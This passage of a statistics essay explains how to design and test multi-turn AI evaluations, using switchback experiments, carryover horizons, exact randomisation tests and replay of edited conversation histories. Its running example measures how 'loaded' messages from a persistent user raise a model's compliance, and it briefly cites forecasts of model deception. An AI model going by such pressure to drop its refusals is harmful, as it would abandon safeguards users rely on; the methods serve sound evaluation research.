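| Loaded | Loaded | a + 0.30 |

If the tester tosses a fair coin at every turn, half of the loaded messages follow a loaded message and half follow a neutral one, so the average score after a loaded message is a + 0.20. Neutral messages are split the same way, so the average score after a neutral message is a + 0.10. The difference is 0.10, which is the correct current-turn effect.

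Now suppose the tester alternates loaded and neutral messages, starting with a loaded one. After the first turn, every loaded message follows a neutral one and scores a + 0.10, while every neutral message follows a loaded one and scores a + 0.20. The difference is −0.10, so the loaded message appears to make the model safer. Alternation breaks the rule that each probability must be strictly between 0 and 1 given the past, because after the first turn the past determines every message. Tossing a coin for the first message doesn't fix this, and neither does a longer conversation.

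The total effect, the difference between loading every message and loading none, is 0.30. The current-turn effect is only a third of that, so a tester who reported it alone would understate what a persistent user could achieve.

Delayed effects like this are plausible in AI conversations. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) treats a conversation as a chain of states and reports evidence that a behaviour such as hallucination at one turn makes the same behaviour more likely at the next. But a run of hard questions could also produce a run of hallucinations, which is a reason to prefer random assignment where possible.

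If the tester in the example also estimated the effect of the previous message and got 0.20, the two effects would add up to 0.30. Lin and Ding (2025), in *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments*, show that an ordinary regression of outcomes on assignments can estimate such effects. Because the assignments are randomised, the estimates approach the right values as the experiment gets longer, even if the regression equation is wrong.

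Adding up the effects of individual messages can give the wrong total when carryover lasts longer than one turn, because messages may work only in combination. Suppose a model complies only when the current message and the two before it are all loaded. If a fair coin decides whether each message is loaded, each of the three has an average effect of 0.25, since the other two are both loaded a quarter of the time. The three effects add up to 0.75, but the total effect is 1.

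### Recovering the total effect from runs

Bojinov and colleagues estimate the total effect directly by assuming a carryover horizon, m. In a conversation, this assumption means that a reply after m + 1 loaded messages in a row has the same score as if every message since the start had been loaded, and likewise for neutral messages. Their estimator uses only the replies at the end of such runs and divides each score by the probability of the run.

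If the tester tosses a fair coin at every turn, a run of m + 1 loaded messages has a probability of ½ multiplied by itself m + 1 times. The estimator therefore multiplies each usable score by 4 when m is one, by 8 when m is two and by 16 when m is three. Consider a four-turn conversation with m = 1 and the path loaded, loaded, neutral, neutral. Turn two ends a loaded run and turn four ends a neutral run. Turn three has a mixed history, so the tester drops it, and the estimate is:

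τ̂ = (4Y₂ − 4Y₄)/3

The 3 is the number of turns that could have ended a run. Under the scoring rule from the previous example with a = 0.3, Y₂ is 0.6 and Y₄ is 0.3, so the estimate is 0.4. Across all 16 paths the estimates average exactly 0.30, as they should, but they range from −1.2 when every message is neutral to 2.4 when every message is loaded.

Usable runs become rare as the horizon gets longer. If carryover can last through a whole ten-turn conversation, only two of the 1,024 paths are usable, the one with ten loaded messages and the one with ten neutral ones. The tester would do much better to toss one coin for the whole conversation, which is the design this approach was meant to improve on. Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge that when m is close to the length of the experiment, the variance is typically too large to draw meaningful conclusions. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback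 Experiments* (2026), a more recent design for several units at once, also focuses on carryover that ends after a fixed number of periods and leaves unlimited carryover to future work. This gap matters for language models because their carryover may have no such limit.

When m is small, the tester can get more usable runs by tossing the coin less often and keeping each result for a block of turns, but longer blocks leave fewer independent tosses. Bojinov and colleagues use a minimax criterion, looking for the schedule with the smallest worst-case expected squared error when all outcomes lie within a fixed bound. If the number of turns is a multiple of m and at least 4m, the tester should toss a fair coin at turns 1, 2m + 1, 3m + 1 and so on, with the first and last blocks each 2m turns long.

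For twelve turns and m = 2, that means tossing a coin at turns 1, 5, 7 and 9. The blocks cover turns 1 to 4, 5 to 6, 7 to 8 and 9 to 12. Any three consecutive turns fall within at most two blocks, so the estimator multiplies usable scores by 2 or 4 instead of 8.

Most of the benefit comes from using blocks at all. With 120 periods and m = 2, tossing the coin every period makes the worst-case squared error 27% larger than the best schedule does, but tossing it every three periods makes it only 4% larger. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) improves on fixed blocks by making the length of each run random, with a chance of switching that depends on how long the current run has lasted. In long experiments, this cuts the worst-case squared error by at least 32% compared with the standard design, which randomises fixed blocks independently.

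### When the tester gets m wrong

Overestimating how long carryover lasts makes the result less precise, while underestimating it makes the result wrong. Bojinov and colleagues simulated 120 periods in which carryover lasted two periods and the total effect was 3, then designed and analysed the experiment under three assumptions about m, the length of the carryover.

| Assumed m | Average estimate | Variance of the estimate |
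|---|---|---|
| 1 (too short) | 2.02 | 4.00 |
| 2 (correct) | 3.02 | 7.96 |
| 3 (too long) | 3.01 | 11.92 |

The biased estimate has the smallest variance, so a tester who picked the m with the narrowest confidence interval would choose badly. The figure of 2.02 is the effect of loading the present and previous periods, given whatever came before them, not the total effect. The researchers conclude that it's better to set m slightly above the true horizon than well below it. Fisher's test of the sharp null remains valid in either case, because that hypothesis rules out carryover of any length.

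Even with the correct horizon, the estimate in this simulation has a standard deviation of 2.8, almost as large as the effect, and 120 turns would already be an unusually long conversation. The researchers recommend experiments at least 100 times as long as the horizon to tell two candidate horizons apart. For carryover of five turns, that means more than 500 turns for each candidate.

Having many scores doesn't solve this problem if there are few coin tosses. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that sets one of two fares for each block of 1,000 requests. After 20,000 requests, the company has only 20 independent assignments. The paper also provides exact tests of a proposed horizon.

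### Why not just start more conversations?

Switchback experiments, which switch one unit back and forth between treatment and control, exist because some units are scarce. A ride-hailing company has to treat a whole city as one unit because drivers in the same city affect each other. AHL had ten markets and could not create more.

An AI tester can usually run another conversation for a few cents. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) ran 1,200 independent conversations of 28 turns between two AI models to find out which reminders keep a model in an assigned role. It compared six conditions across four models and two versions of the role, repeating each combination 25 times. Some conditions scheduled reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24, while in others the timing depended on the conversation. The study could examine timing without randomising individual turns because it gave different conversations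 different schedules.

This is a strong objection to estimating a total effect from one long conversation. With plenty of conversations, the tester can load every message in half of them and no message in the other half, then compare the final replies. Every conversation is usable, the estimator only doubles each score, and the answer is right however long carryover lasts. Assuming a horizon here could introduce bias and would have no benefit.

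The objection is weaker when the tester tosses a coin at every turn of many conversations. With one assignment and one score per five-turn conversation, detecting a five-point shift takes 15,700 replies. If every turn has its own assignment and score, and the tester first subtracts the typical score of 0.5, 628 conversations (3,140 replies) are enough to estimate the immediate effect.

Randomising turns saves fewer conversations when the effect is delayed. For an effect one turn later, the first reply in each conversation can't be used, so the tester needs about 785 conversations. For the effect of the first message on the fifth reply, each conversation supplies only one usable score, so the tester again needs 3,140. But those 3,140 conversations also provide estimates for every shorter delay, so a tester who wants to know when a loaded message acts, as well as whether it does, learns much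 more from each one.

*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) provides methods for experiments with many units and many time steps. Its units are products in an online shop; in a conversation test, the units would be conversations and the time steps would be turns. The design treats a fixed share of the products at each step and treats every product equally often. In simulations and on real shopping data, this gives much more precise estimates than randomising each product and step independently. With 100 conversations of ten turns and a share of one half, a tester would load 50 messages at each turn and five in each conversation.

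Missault and colleagues make a separate estimate for each product and calculate the standard error from how much these estimates vary. A tester would make one estimate per conversation, so that dependence between turns could not make the interval too narrow. When there is carryover, however, the tester needs to know how long it lasts to use this method. Balancing each conversation also weakens the earlier guarantee. Once a conversation has had its five loaded messages, the remaining assignments are fixed, so the estimate of the current-turn effect is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased for every length of carryover. Independent coin flips give noisier estimates, but they are the better choice for a tester who doesn't trust any assumption about how long carryover lasts.

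### Where conversations are scarce

Conversations are harder to collect in large numbers when real people take part. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) studied students in a psychotherapy class who practised with an AI simulation. Because the class was limited in size, the study randomised each student again after every practice session instead of once at the start. The system chose one of four review activities, each with a 25% chance regardless of what had happened before. The activities differed in whether the student received AI feedback and whether the student reflected on the whole session or on single remarks. Students started sessions when they wanted to, so some were randomised many more times than others.

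*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) used a similar design over 30 days. Each day, it randomly assigned every participant to one of five systems for producing a motivational message. Some of the systems used a language model. The daily assignment let the researchers compare the systems within the same person. In both studies, the main carryover concern is that people remember yesterday's message or last week's feedback, and testers can't reset them as they can an AI by starting a new conversation.

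Shared memory is another case, because conversations in the same account can affect each other, as drivers in the same city do. A tester with only one account, such as a company's single shared assistant, can't randomise accounts but could use the ride-hailing design, switching the whole account between loaded and neutral messages for blocks of time. The horizon would depend on how long the assistant keeps and uses saved information, which the tester may be able to look up or control.

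A long-running agent is probably the closest match to the trading experiments because it has a single history. If it completes 500 tasks in a week, the tester can toss a coin before each one to decide whether the task's instructions include the loaded text, then score the result. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the immediate effect would be unbiased even though the agent carries a week of text into its last task. Estimating what would happen if every task included the loaded text would again require a horizon, and the tester would have little basis for choosing a short one because text accumulates all week.

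## An exact test of how many turns back an effect reaches

Estimating the total effect for a long-running agent requires a carryover horizon. Guessing the horizon is unreliable, but a randomisation test can at least show that a proposed one is too short. The hypothesis is that messages more than m turns back have no effect on the present reply. If m is zero, only the present message can affect it. The methods in this section come from research on social networks, schools, clinical trials and ride-hailing, and AI conversations are a new setting for them.

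### Why plain reshuffling fails

Suppose a tester runs a two-turn conversation with two neutral messages, and the model refuses at turn two. The tester wants to test m = 0, meaning the first message has no effect on the second score. For each pair of messages the conversation might have received, the tester knows the following about the second score.

| First message | Second message | Score at turn two |
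|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 (observed) |
| Loaded | Neutral | 0 (follows from the hypothesis) |
| Neutral | Loaded | Unknown |
| Loaded | Loaded | Unknown |

The last two scores are unknown because the hypothesis allows the second message to have an immediate effect. Plain reshuffling would sometimes give this conversation a loaded second message, and the tester would then need one of those scores. If the tester used the observed 0 instead, the test would be Fisher's test of no effect at all, so a small p-value might reflect only the immediate effect.

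The hypothesis of no total effect sets the score after all loaded messages equal to the score after all neutral ones, but it does not specify the score after a mixture of the two.

Statisticians call such hypotheses partially sharp. In *Multiple conditional randomization tests*, Zhang and Zhao (2021) define a hypothesis as sharp if, for every pair of assignments, every unit's outcome under one assignment follows from its outcome under the other. Otherwise, it is partially sharp. Zhong (2024) explains in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* that a test can lose the usual guarantee about false positives if it uses whatever outcomes are available for each reshuffle, because the set of available outcomes changes from one reshuffle to the next.

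In a simulation by Liu and Zhong, constant treatment and constant control give identical outcomes, so there is no total effect, but outcomes contain random noise only when the last three assignments match. Fisher's test could reject too often, especially when the noise included extreme values. The observed statistic uses only noisy outcomes from the ends of constant runs, while the reshuffled statistics also include steady outcomes from mixed periods, which makes the observed value look more unusual than it is. Rejecting the sharp null is correct because the assignments do change outcomes, but it would be wrong to conclude that there is a total effect.

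### Keeping only what the hypothesis determines

*Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) addresses the same problem in social networks, with distance measured in links instead of turns. The aim is to test whether treating a person affects that person's friends of friends, while allowing for effects on the person and on immediate friends.

They analyse a smaller, "artificial" experiment contained in the real one. The analyst chooses focal units, the only units whose outcomes enter the statistic, and groups the possible assignments into sets. If the hypothesis is true, no focal unit's outcome changes between assignments in the same set. Drawing an assignment in the original experiment is equivalent to drawing a set and then drawing an assignment from it. The test repeats only the second draw, which makes it a conditional randomisation test.

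For example, a tester might toss a coin for each of eight conversations to decide whether it gets the loaded turn. If four get it, the tester can compare the result with just the 70 assignments that also have four, because all 70 are equally likely once that number is fixed. The table of 70 draws in the eight-conversation example is therefore valid for these coin tosses too.

In *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units*, Basse, Feller and Toulis (2017) let the choice of focal units depend on the assignment that actually occurred, as long as the redraws use the right probabilities given that choice. They analysed a Philadelphia experiment on school absence that treated one student in each randomly chosen household. To test for effects on other students in the household, they excluded the treated students, whose outcomes had no bearing on the question.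 This increased the test's power by about a third over earlier methods.

### Liu and Zhong's test for a total effect

Liu and Zhong apply this idea to switchback experiments in a paper posted in February 2026 and revised that September. Their test has six steps.

1. Before the experiment, the analyst chooses m and merges consecutive blocks into sections of at least m + 1 periods. A block is a stretch of time governed by one coin toss.
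2. After the experiment, the analyst keeps the sections that had the same treatment throughout and sets the mixed ones aside.
3. In each kept section, the analyst drops the outcomes from the first m periods, because treatment before the section began may still affect them.
4. The analyst compares the remaining outcomes in the treated and control sections.
5. The analyst redraws the treatment of each kept section as a whole, leaving the outcomes and the mixed sections as they were, and recalculates the statistic.
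6. After many redraws, the analyst calculates the p-value in the same way as in Fisher's test.

In the ride-hailing example, the fare for each block of 1,000 requests is $2 or $2.20 a mile, and the analyst merges each pair of blocks into a section. The fares for the first six blocks are $2, $2, $2.20, $2.20, $2 and $2.20, so the first two sections are constant and the third is mixed. If m is 200 requests, the test uses requests 201 to 2,000 and 2,201 to 4,000.

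The analyst must fix the section boundaries in advance. If the analyst set them around the runs that occurred, a redraw of the treatments could join two runs into one and change which outcomes are usable. With fixed boundaries, a constant section stays constant whichever treatment it gets, so every redraw uses the same outcomes.

Redraws must also allow for the fact that the analyst keeps only constant sections. If q is each block's chance of treatment, the chance that a kept section of r blocks is a treated one is:

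p = qʳ / [qʳ + (1 − q)ʳ]

With fair coins this is one half. With a 25% chance per block and two blocks per section, it is 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.5625), or 0.1. An analyst who redrew sections with a 25% chance would therefore get the wrong p-value.

In simulations, the test's false-positive rate stayed near 5% even when the noise included extreme values. The researchers also simulated a ride-hailing market with 300 vehicles and 300,000 requests. When both arms used the same prices, the test rejected in 4.0% to 6.0% of runs with m = 250. When the prices differed, it generally rejected more often than Fisher's test.

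However, the guarantee depends on m. If carryover lasts longer than m periods, treatment before a section can still affect the outcomes the analyst kept.

### How few sections limit the p-value

With fair coins and k kept sections, there are 2ᵏ equally likely reassignments, including the actual one, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/2ᵏ. The minimum is 0.063 with four sections and 0.031 with five, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five. A two-sided test needs at least six, because reversing every section's assignment gives a statistic of the same size with the opposite sign.

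Keeping five sections can be difficult. A section of two blocks is constant half the time, one of three blocks a quarter of the time, and one of six blocks only once in 32. Liu and Zhong work through a case with 300 blocks of 1,000 requests and a horizon of 5,000. Each section then needs six blocks, which gives 50 sections, and the analyst keeps 1.56 of them on average. The chance of keeping fewer than five is 98%, so even with 300,000 outcomes the analyst could almost never reject the hypothesis, however large the effect.

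A single AI conversation reaches this limit much sooner. Suppose a tester tosses a coin at each of 20 turns and assumes m = 1. The conversation then has ten two-turn sections, each with one usable reply. In 38% of such conversations, fewer than five sections are constant.

A long-running agent gives the tester more tasks to work with. With 500 tasks, m = 4 and a coin toss before every task, there are 100 sections of five tasks, but each has only a one-in-16 chance of being constant. The tester keeps about six on average, and has a 24% chance of keeping fewer than five. If the tester instead tosses the coin once every five tasks, every section is constant and all 100 can be kept. With one toss every ten tasks, there are 50 sections, each with six usable tasks instead of one. The tester can do these calculations before running any tasks.

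### Testing the horizon itself

The total-effect test assumes that nothing more than m periods back affects an outcome. To test whether this horizon is too short, Liu and Zhong pair each odd-numbered section with the section after it. They drop the first m outcomes of the later section, keep its assignments fixed, and redraw only the assignment of the earlier section's last block. If the assumption holds, the redraw cannot change the remaining outcomes. If those outcomes differ greatly depending on what the earlier block received, the horizon is probably too short.

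In the fare example, the test keeps the $2.20 fare for requests 2,001 to 4,000 and redraws the fare for requests 1,001 to 2,000. It then compares the outcomes for requests 2,201 to 4,000. The test allows the later fare to have any immediate effect, because that fare stays the same in every redraw.

This test doesn't require constant sections, so it uses every pair. In a conversation with a coin toss at every turn and m = 1, the tester redraws the message at turn two, keeps the messages at turns three and four, and scores the reply at turn four. The next pair is the message at turn six and the reply at turn eight. A 20-turn conversation contains five pairs, just enough for a p-value of 0.031. With sections of the minimum length, five pairs take 10(m + 1) turns, which is 60 turns for m = 5 and 100 turns for m = 9.

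### From the shortest horizon upwards

A tester who doesn't know the horizon can test several, from shortest to longest, and stop at the first one the test does not reject. This keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5% without a correction for the number of tests.

This is because the hypotheses are nested. If nothing more than three turns back matters, then nothing more than four turns back matters either. Suppose the true horizon is three. The hypotheses for zero, one and two are false, so rejecting them is correct. The tester must reject the hypothesis for three before rejecting any other true hypothesis, and the chance of that first false rejection is at most 5%.

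The result is a lower bound on how long carryover lasts. If the tester rejects horizons of zero, one and two turns but not three, carryover lasts at least three turns, with 95% confidence, and may last much longer. A test can fail to reject a horizon simply because it has little power, so Liu and Zhong are right to warn, in their September revision, against treating the first unrejected horizon as an estimate. In February, they had described the procedure as delivering "an interpretable estimate" of how long carryover lasts.

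Delayed effects are one cause of low power. In simulations, the test was best at detecting carryover that began just beyond the proposed horizon and worse at detecting more distant effects. Suppose a loaded message changes only the reply five turns later. With one-turn sections, the test of m = 0 uses the reply immediately after the redrawn message, where there is no effect, so the tester would usually find no carryover and stop there. Effects at different delays can also cancel out, for instance if a message makes the model more compliant at first and more cautious later.

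The proofs do not cover using the same outcomes to find the first unrejected horizon and then to run the total-effect test with it. When Liu and Zhong tried this in the simulated market with identical prices, false positives stayed between 4.1% and 5.9%. That is only mildly reassuring, because identical prices produce no carryover, so no horizon could be too short. A tester should choose the horizon for the total-effect test beforehand, or estimate it from a separate set of conversations.

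Bojinov and colleagues test a horizon by comparing estimates that assume different values of m. The estimates come from two similar experiments, or from two stretches of one experiment that are too far apart to affect each other. If the shorter horizon is long enough, both estimate the same quantity, so a large difference suggests that the shorter horizon is too short. This method relies on a large-sample approximation and needs a lot of data. In their 120-period simulation, the estimates for m = 1 and m = 2 differed by 1 on average, but the difference between two independent experiments would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. *Carryover detection in switchback experimentation* (Missault and Masoero, 2025) also compares estimators that assume different lags. The exact test is safer for short experiments, though it cannot make up for a lack of data.

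### Testing whether later messages affect earlier scores

Both of Liu and Zhong's tests assume non-anticipation, meaning that future treatments don't affect current outcomes. This assumption could fail in ride-hailing, where a rider might turn down a $2.20 fare after learning that it is about to fall to $2.

To test the assumption, the assignments are fixed up to a point chosen in advance and redrawn after it, and the test checks whether outcomes are associated with the next period's treatment. If the assumption holds, two assignment sequences must have the same outcomes only until they diverge, so the number of usable outcomes varies between redraws. The test therefore compares the observed sequence with each redraw separately, using only outcomes from before the two diverge. Doubling the share of redraws whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one gives a valid p-value, which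 the share alone is not.

With a language model, the test is useful only if the grader read whole transcripts. The tester could check whether the score at one turn is associated with the random assignment at the next. Regrading would be more reliable, but the test can show whether old scores have a problem.

### Sixteen two-turn conversations

The simplest carryover test for conversations needs only two turns. Suppose a tester runs 16 conversations and randomly assigns four to each of the four combinations of first and second message. The tester wants to know whether the first message affects the second reply, whatever effect the second message has.

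| Second message | Compliance after a loaded first message | Compliance after a neutral first message |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Neutral | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

There are about 63 million ways to make the original assignment, but the tester uses only those that leave every second message unchanged. Within each group of eight, there are 70 ways to choose the four conversations with a loaded first message, which gives 70 × 70, or 4,900, equally likely reassignments.

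As in the eight-conversation example, five of the 70 choices in each group put all three compliant conversations in the loaded arm. Both groups do this in 5 × 5, or 25, of the 4,900 reassignments, and none gives a larger difference. The one-sided p-value is 25/4,900, or about 0.005. The tester can reject a horizon of zero and conclude that the first message changed the second reply in at least one conversation.

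Each group alone would give a p-value of 0.071, so the evidence comes from combining them. If the loaded second message made the model comply in all eight conversations that received it, that group would contribute nothing and the combined p-value would also be 0.071. The test would still be valid, but the tester would have wasted half the conversations. A target question is more useful if the model sometimes answers it and sometimes refuses.

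### Many conversations instead of one long series

Using many conversations removes the main limit on the horizon test. Testing m = 9 in one conversation takes about 100 turns to get five pairs, but separate conversations need only 11 turns each. The tester redraws the first message, keeps the next ten as they were, and compares the scores at turn 11. Every conversation adds a random assignment, so the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of conversations instead of their length.

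The later messages can differ between conversations. If the tester chose each first message by a separate coin toss, the hypothesis determines what each conversation would have scored under either result, given its own later messages. Grouping similar conversations can reduce noise, but the test is valid without it. If the later messages are the same in every conversation, the test becomes Fisher's ordinary test of one loaded turn. Conditioning on the later messages is useful because it lets the tester reuse data from an experiment that randomised every turn. Holding those messages fixed is harder to justify when they depend on the model's replies.

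Separate conversations also make delayed effects easier to find, because the tester can directly measure how the first message affects any later reply. But using an exact test doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to detect a small effect.

Researchers already use exact tests on conversation data. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of how language models leak training data, ran 120 comparisons, including some of the effect of conversation history, with both a rank-based test and an exact sign-flip test. The two agreed at the 5% level in 115 cases. In the other five, only the rank-based test was significant, because a few conversations with very large differences affected the mean but not the ranks. A tester should therefore choose the statistic before seeing the results. None of the comparisons tested how many turns back the influence of history reaches.

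When groups of conversations aren't comparable enough for a single statistic, the tester can combine their p-values instead. For two p-values with product k, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of k(1 − ln k). For the two groups of eight, k is 0.0051 and the combined p-value is 0.032, which is much weaker evidence than the 0.005 from the single statistic. The single statistic is better when both groups use the same scoring scale.

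Combining p-values is harder when the tests share conversations. Zhang and Zhao solve this problem for clinical trials in which everyone starts without a treatment and switches to it permanently at a random time. To measure the effect one period after the switch, they compare people who switched at time one only with those who switched at times three, five and so on, and people who switched at time two only with those who switched at times four, six and so on. The analyst can then combine the p-values as if they were independent. If the analyst instead compared each group with everyone who switched at least two periods later, the same people would appear in several overlapping comparisons.

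The same design would suit a test of persistent pressure on an AI model. The simulated user would start sending loaded messages at a random turn and never stop, and the tester would measure how many turns then pass before the model's behaviour changes.

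## The case for replaying a conversation with its history changed

Every design so far compares different conversations or different turns, because each receives either the loaded message or the neutral one. With a language model, the tester can instead return to turn two of a saved conversation, replace the loaded message with the neutral one and rerun the rest. This method, called replay, can produce both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same conversation.

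A model that receives its whole history as text retains nothing from earlier runs, so a tester can replay a conversation with its history changed without having to assume that the first run didn't affect the second. Nobody can do this with a person. In a within-subjects experiment, every participant gets both treatments, half in one order and half in the other, so everyone has already had one treatment when they get the other. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) treats this carryover as a major obstacle and needs extra assumptions to estimate the average effect. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers giving survey respondents two kinds of task, which would work only if the first task didn't affect answers to the second. Interviewing people again weeks later makes that assumption more plausible but costs more.

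### What a second run is worth

In the earlier example with four conversations, a randomised experiment could give an estimate of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the random assignment. If the model always answers the same text in the same way, running each conversation with both versions of its history gives individual effects of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average exactly 0.5. The tester also sees how much the effects vary, which is the term Neyman had to leave out of his variance estimate.

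Generalising to similar conversations still requires a sample, but often a much smaller one, because the sample-size formula now uses the variance of the difference between the two runs. Suppose the loaded turn raises compliance from 50% to 55% by switching 5% of conversations from refusal to compliance and none the other way. The variance is then 0.0475, so the tester needs 7.85 × 0.0475 / 0.05², or about 150 conversations, each run twice. Randomising whole conversations would take 3,140. If the turn switches 15% of conversations to compliance and 10% to refusal, the tester needs about 780. The saving disappears if the model is equally likely to comply or refuse each time it is given the same text.

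### Instructions given all at once or piece by piece

The best-known evidence that models do worse over several turns comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a small language model plays the user. It first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one message at a time, picking the piece that best fits the conversation so far.

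Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Their scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. Rewording explains little of this, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer at any turn (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper).

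This comparison doesn't separate the late arrival of information from the effect of the model's own earlier replies, many of which were premature answers. Another condition suggests that the history matters. When a final message restated every piece, GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4 when it received the same pieces in one message with no history. But the final message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, so the history was not the only difference.

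### Replacing the model's replies with one word

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* uses replay to isolate the effect of the model's earlier replies. The researchers ran 627 split instructions from the same six task families through five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five scored 0.137 to 0.224 lower than with complete instructions. The researchers then kept every user message in the finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

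That gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions, possibly because removing replies does harm as well as good. The edit raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the model could no longer build on its earlier code. DeepSeek's scores fell by 0.149, while those of the other four models rose. Among conversations scored yes/no, the edited version succeeded in 303 of the 595 that had originally failed and failed in 195 of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded.

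Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the history, which might itself raise scores. To check this, the researchers repeated the neutral word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the length-matched version by 0.068. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a modest effect is still possible. Even with word counts matched, the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, still differed substantially.

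### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing the whole history can't show which reply mattered, so the researchers selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse with the split instruction than with the complete one. They replaced one earlier reply with the neutral word, left everything before it unchanged, and resent the recorded user messages that followed, with the model writing a new reply to each. They did this separately for each reply before the last, which gave 1,440 usable edited versions, or about six per conversation.

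In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score above the recorded one, and in 100 of those, more than one edit did. Averaged within conversations, 31.5% of edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The mean gain was 0.148.

Edits nearer the start of the conversation helped slightly more (a correlation of −0.139 between position and gain), so the most recent replies were not the most influential. The number of user messages between the edited reply and the end had almost no correlation with the gain (−0.005). The slight advantage of early edits may come from the method, because an early edit makes the model rewrite more replies and so creates more chances for the conversation to turn out differently.

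In Qwen3-14B, helpful edits changed the model's internal state at later user messages slightly more than edits that made no difference, but no single internal measurement identified the influential replies in every task.

### Why failed conversations improve when rerun

The gain of 0.148 comes from comparing new runs with recorded failures, and failures tend to improve when rerun even without changes, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 conversations each have a 50% chance of success and the model's earlier replies have no influence. About 50 will fail. If a tester edits a reply in each of those 50 and reruns them, about 25 will succeed. The edit will appear to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points, but about 25 would also have succeeded without it.

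Chance alone could produce a large improvement here. Laban and colleagues found an average gap of 50 points between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction split across turns, and they advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start again. For yes/no tasks, all the selected conversations had a recorded score of 0, so no edit could make the result worse. A conversation also counts towards the 63.7% figure if any one of its several reruns beats the recorded score. If editing did nothing and each rerun had an independent 15% chance of beating that score, 62% of conversations with six reruns would still improve at least once.

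The right comparison is an unedited replay, in which the model keeps its original reply at the chosen point and writes all the later ones again. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* includes this control for 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. Of 219 edits, 57 scored better than the unedited replay, 127 scored the same and 35 scored worse. The average gain was 0.085, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.154. This is much better evidence that single replies can affect the outcome than the comparison with recorded failures, and it also shows harm that was mostly missed in that comparison.

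The difference between 0.148 and 0.085 cannot be attributed to rerunning, because the larger figure comes from five models and six task families, and the smaller from only one of those models and five task families. Nobody knows how much of the gain would remain for the other four models under the control.

On the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by 0.358 over an unedited replay of the last reply. The effect is large, but these conversations were chosen because they had gone badly. Removing the history of a conversation that went well might help much less, or do some harm.

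The 0.027 gain doesn't have the same selection problem, because it covers conversations that originally succeeded as well as those that failed. If the edit did nothing, the recorded and new versions would be interchangeable, and about as many conversations would switch from failure to success as from success to failure. Instead, 303 switched to success and 195 switched to failure. In a sign-flip test, an imbalance this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Some of the 303 would have succeeded on an unedited rerun, so the edit didn't cause all of those switches. The same test would be invalid for the 237 selected conversations, because selecting on the recorded score means the two versions aren't interchangeable even if the edit does nothing.

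An unedited replay also controls for differences between the original software and the replay software. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by keeping the start of a real ChatGPT conversation and having the new model write the next reply. When GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own recorded conversations, its rates of misbehaviour still differed from those in actual use. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. The worst forecast, for one kind of deception, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the original environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A tester who compared an edited replay with the original recording could easily mistake such a difference for carryover.

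### Real conversations and borrowed histories

Splitting one instruction across several messages is artificial, since each message adds a missing piece of the same task. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 350 real conversations. They replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder and had another AI model judge the new answers. These were about as relevant as answers written with the full history, though their quality was modestly lower. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text or better. Removing the replies had a limited effect partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. A history effect averaged over such conversations will therefore include many turns where the history could change little.

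Earlier replies sometimes caused errors. In one conversation, the user asked for code that analysed data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. When the earlier reply was removed, the code was correct. An AI judge flagged errors of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and every flag disappeared.

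This result shows that a long history alone did not cause the errors, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model cannot carry over an error from a reply that is no longer in its history. The researchers also selected the flagged replies and compared the new ones with the original flags, not with fresh replies to the unedited history. Regression to the mean could therefore account for some of the improvement.

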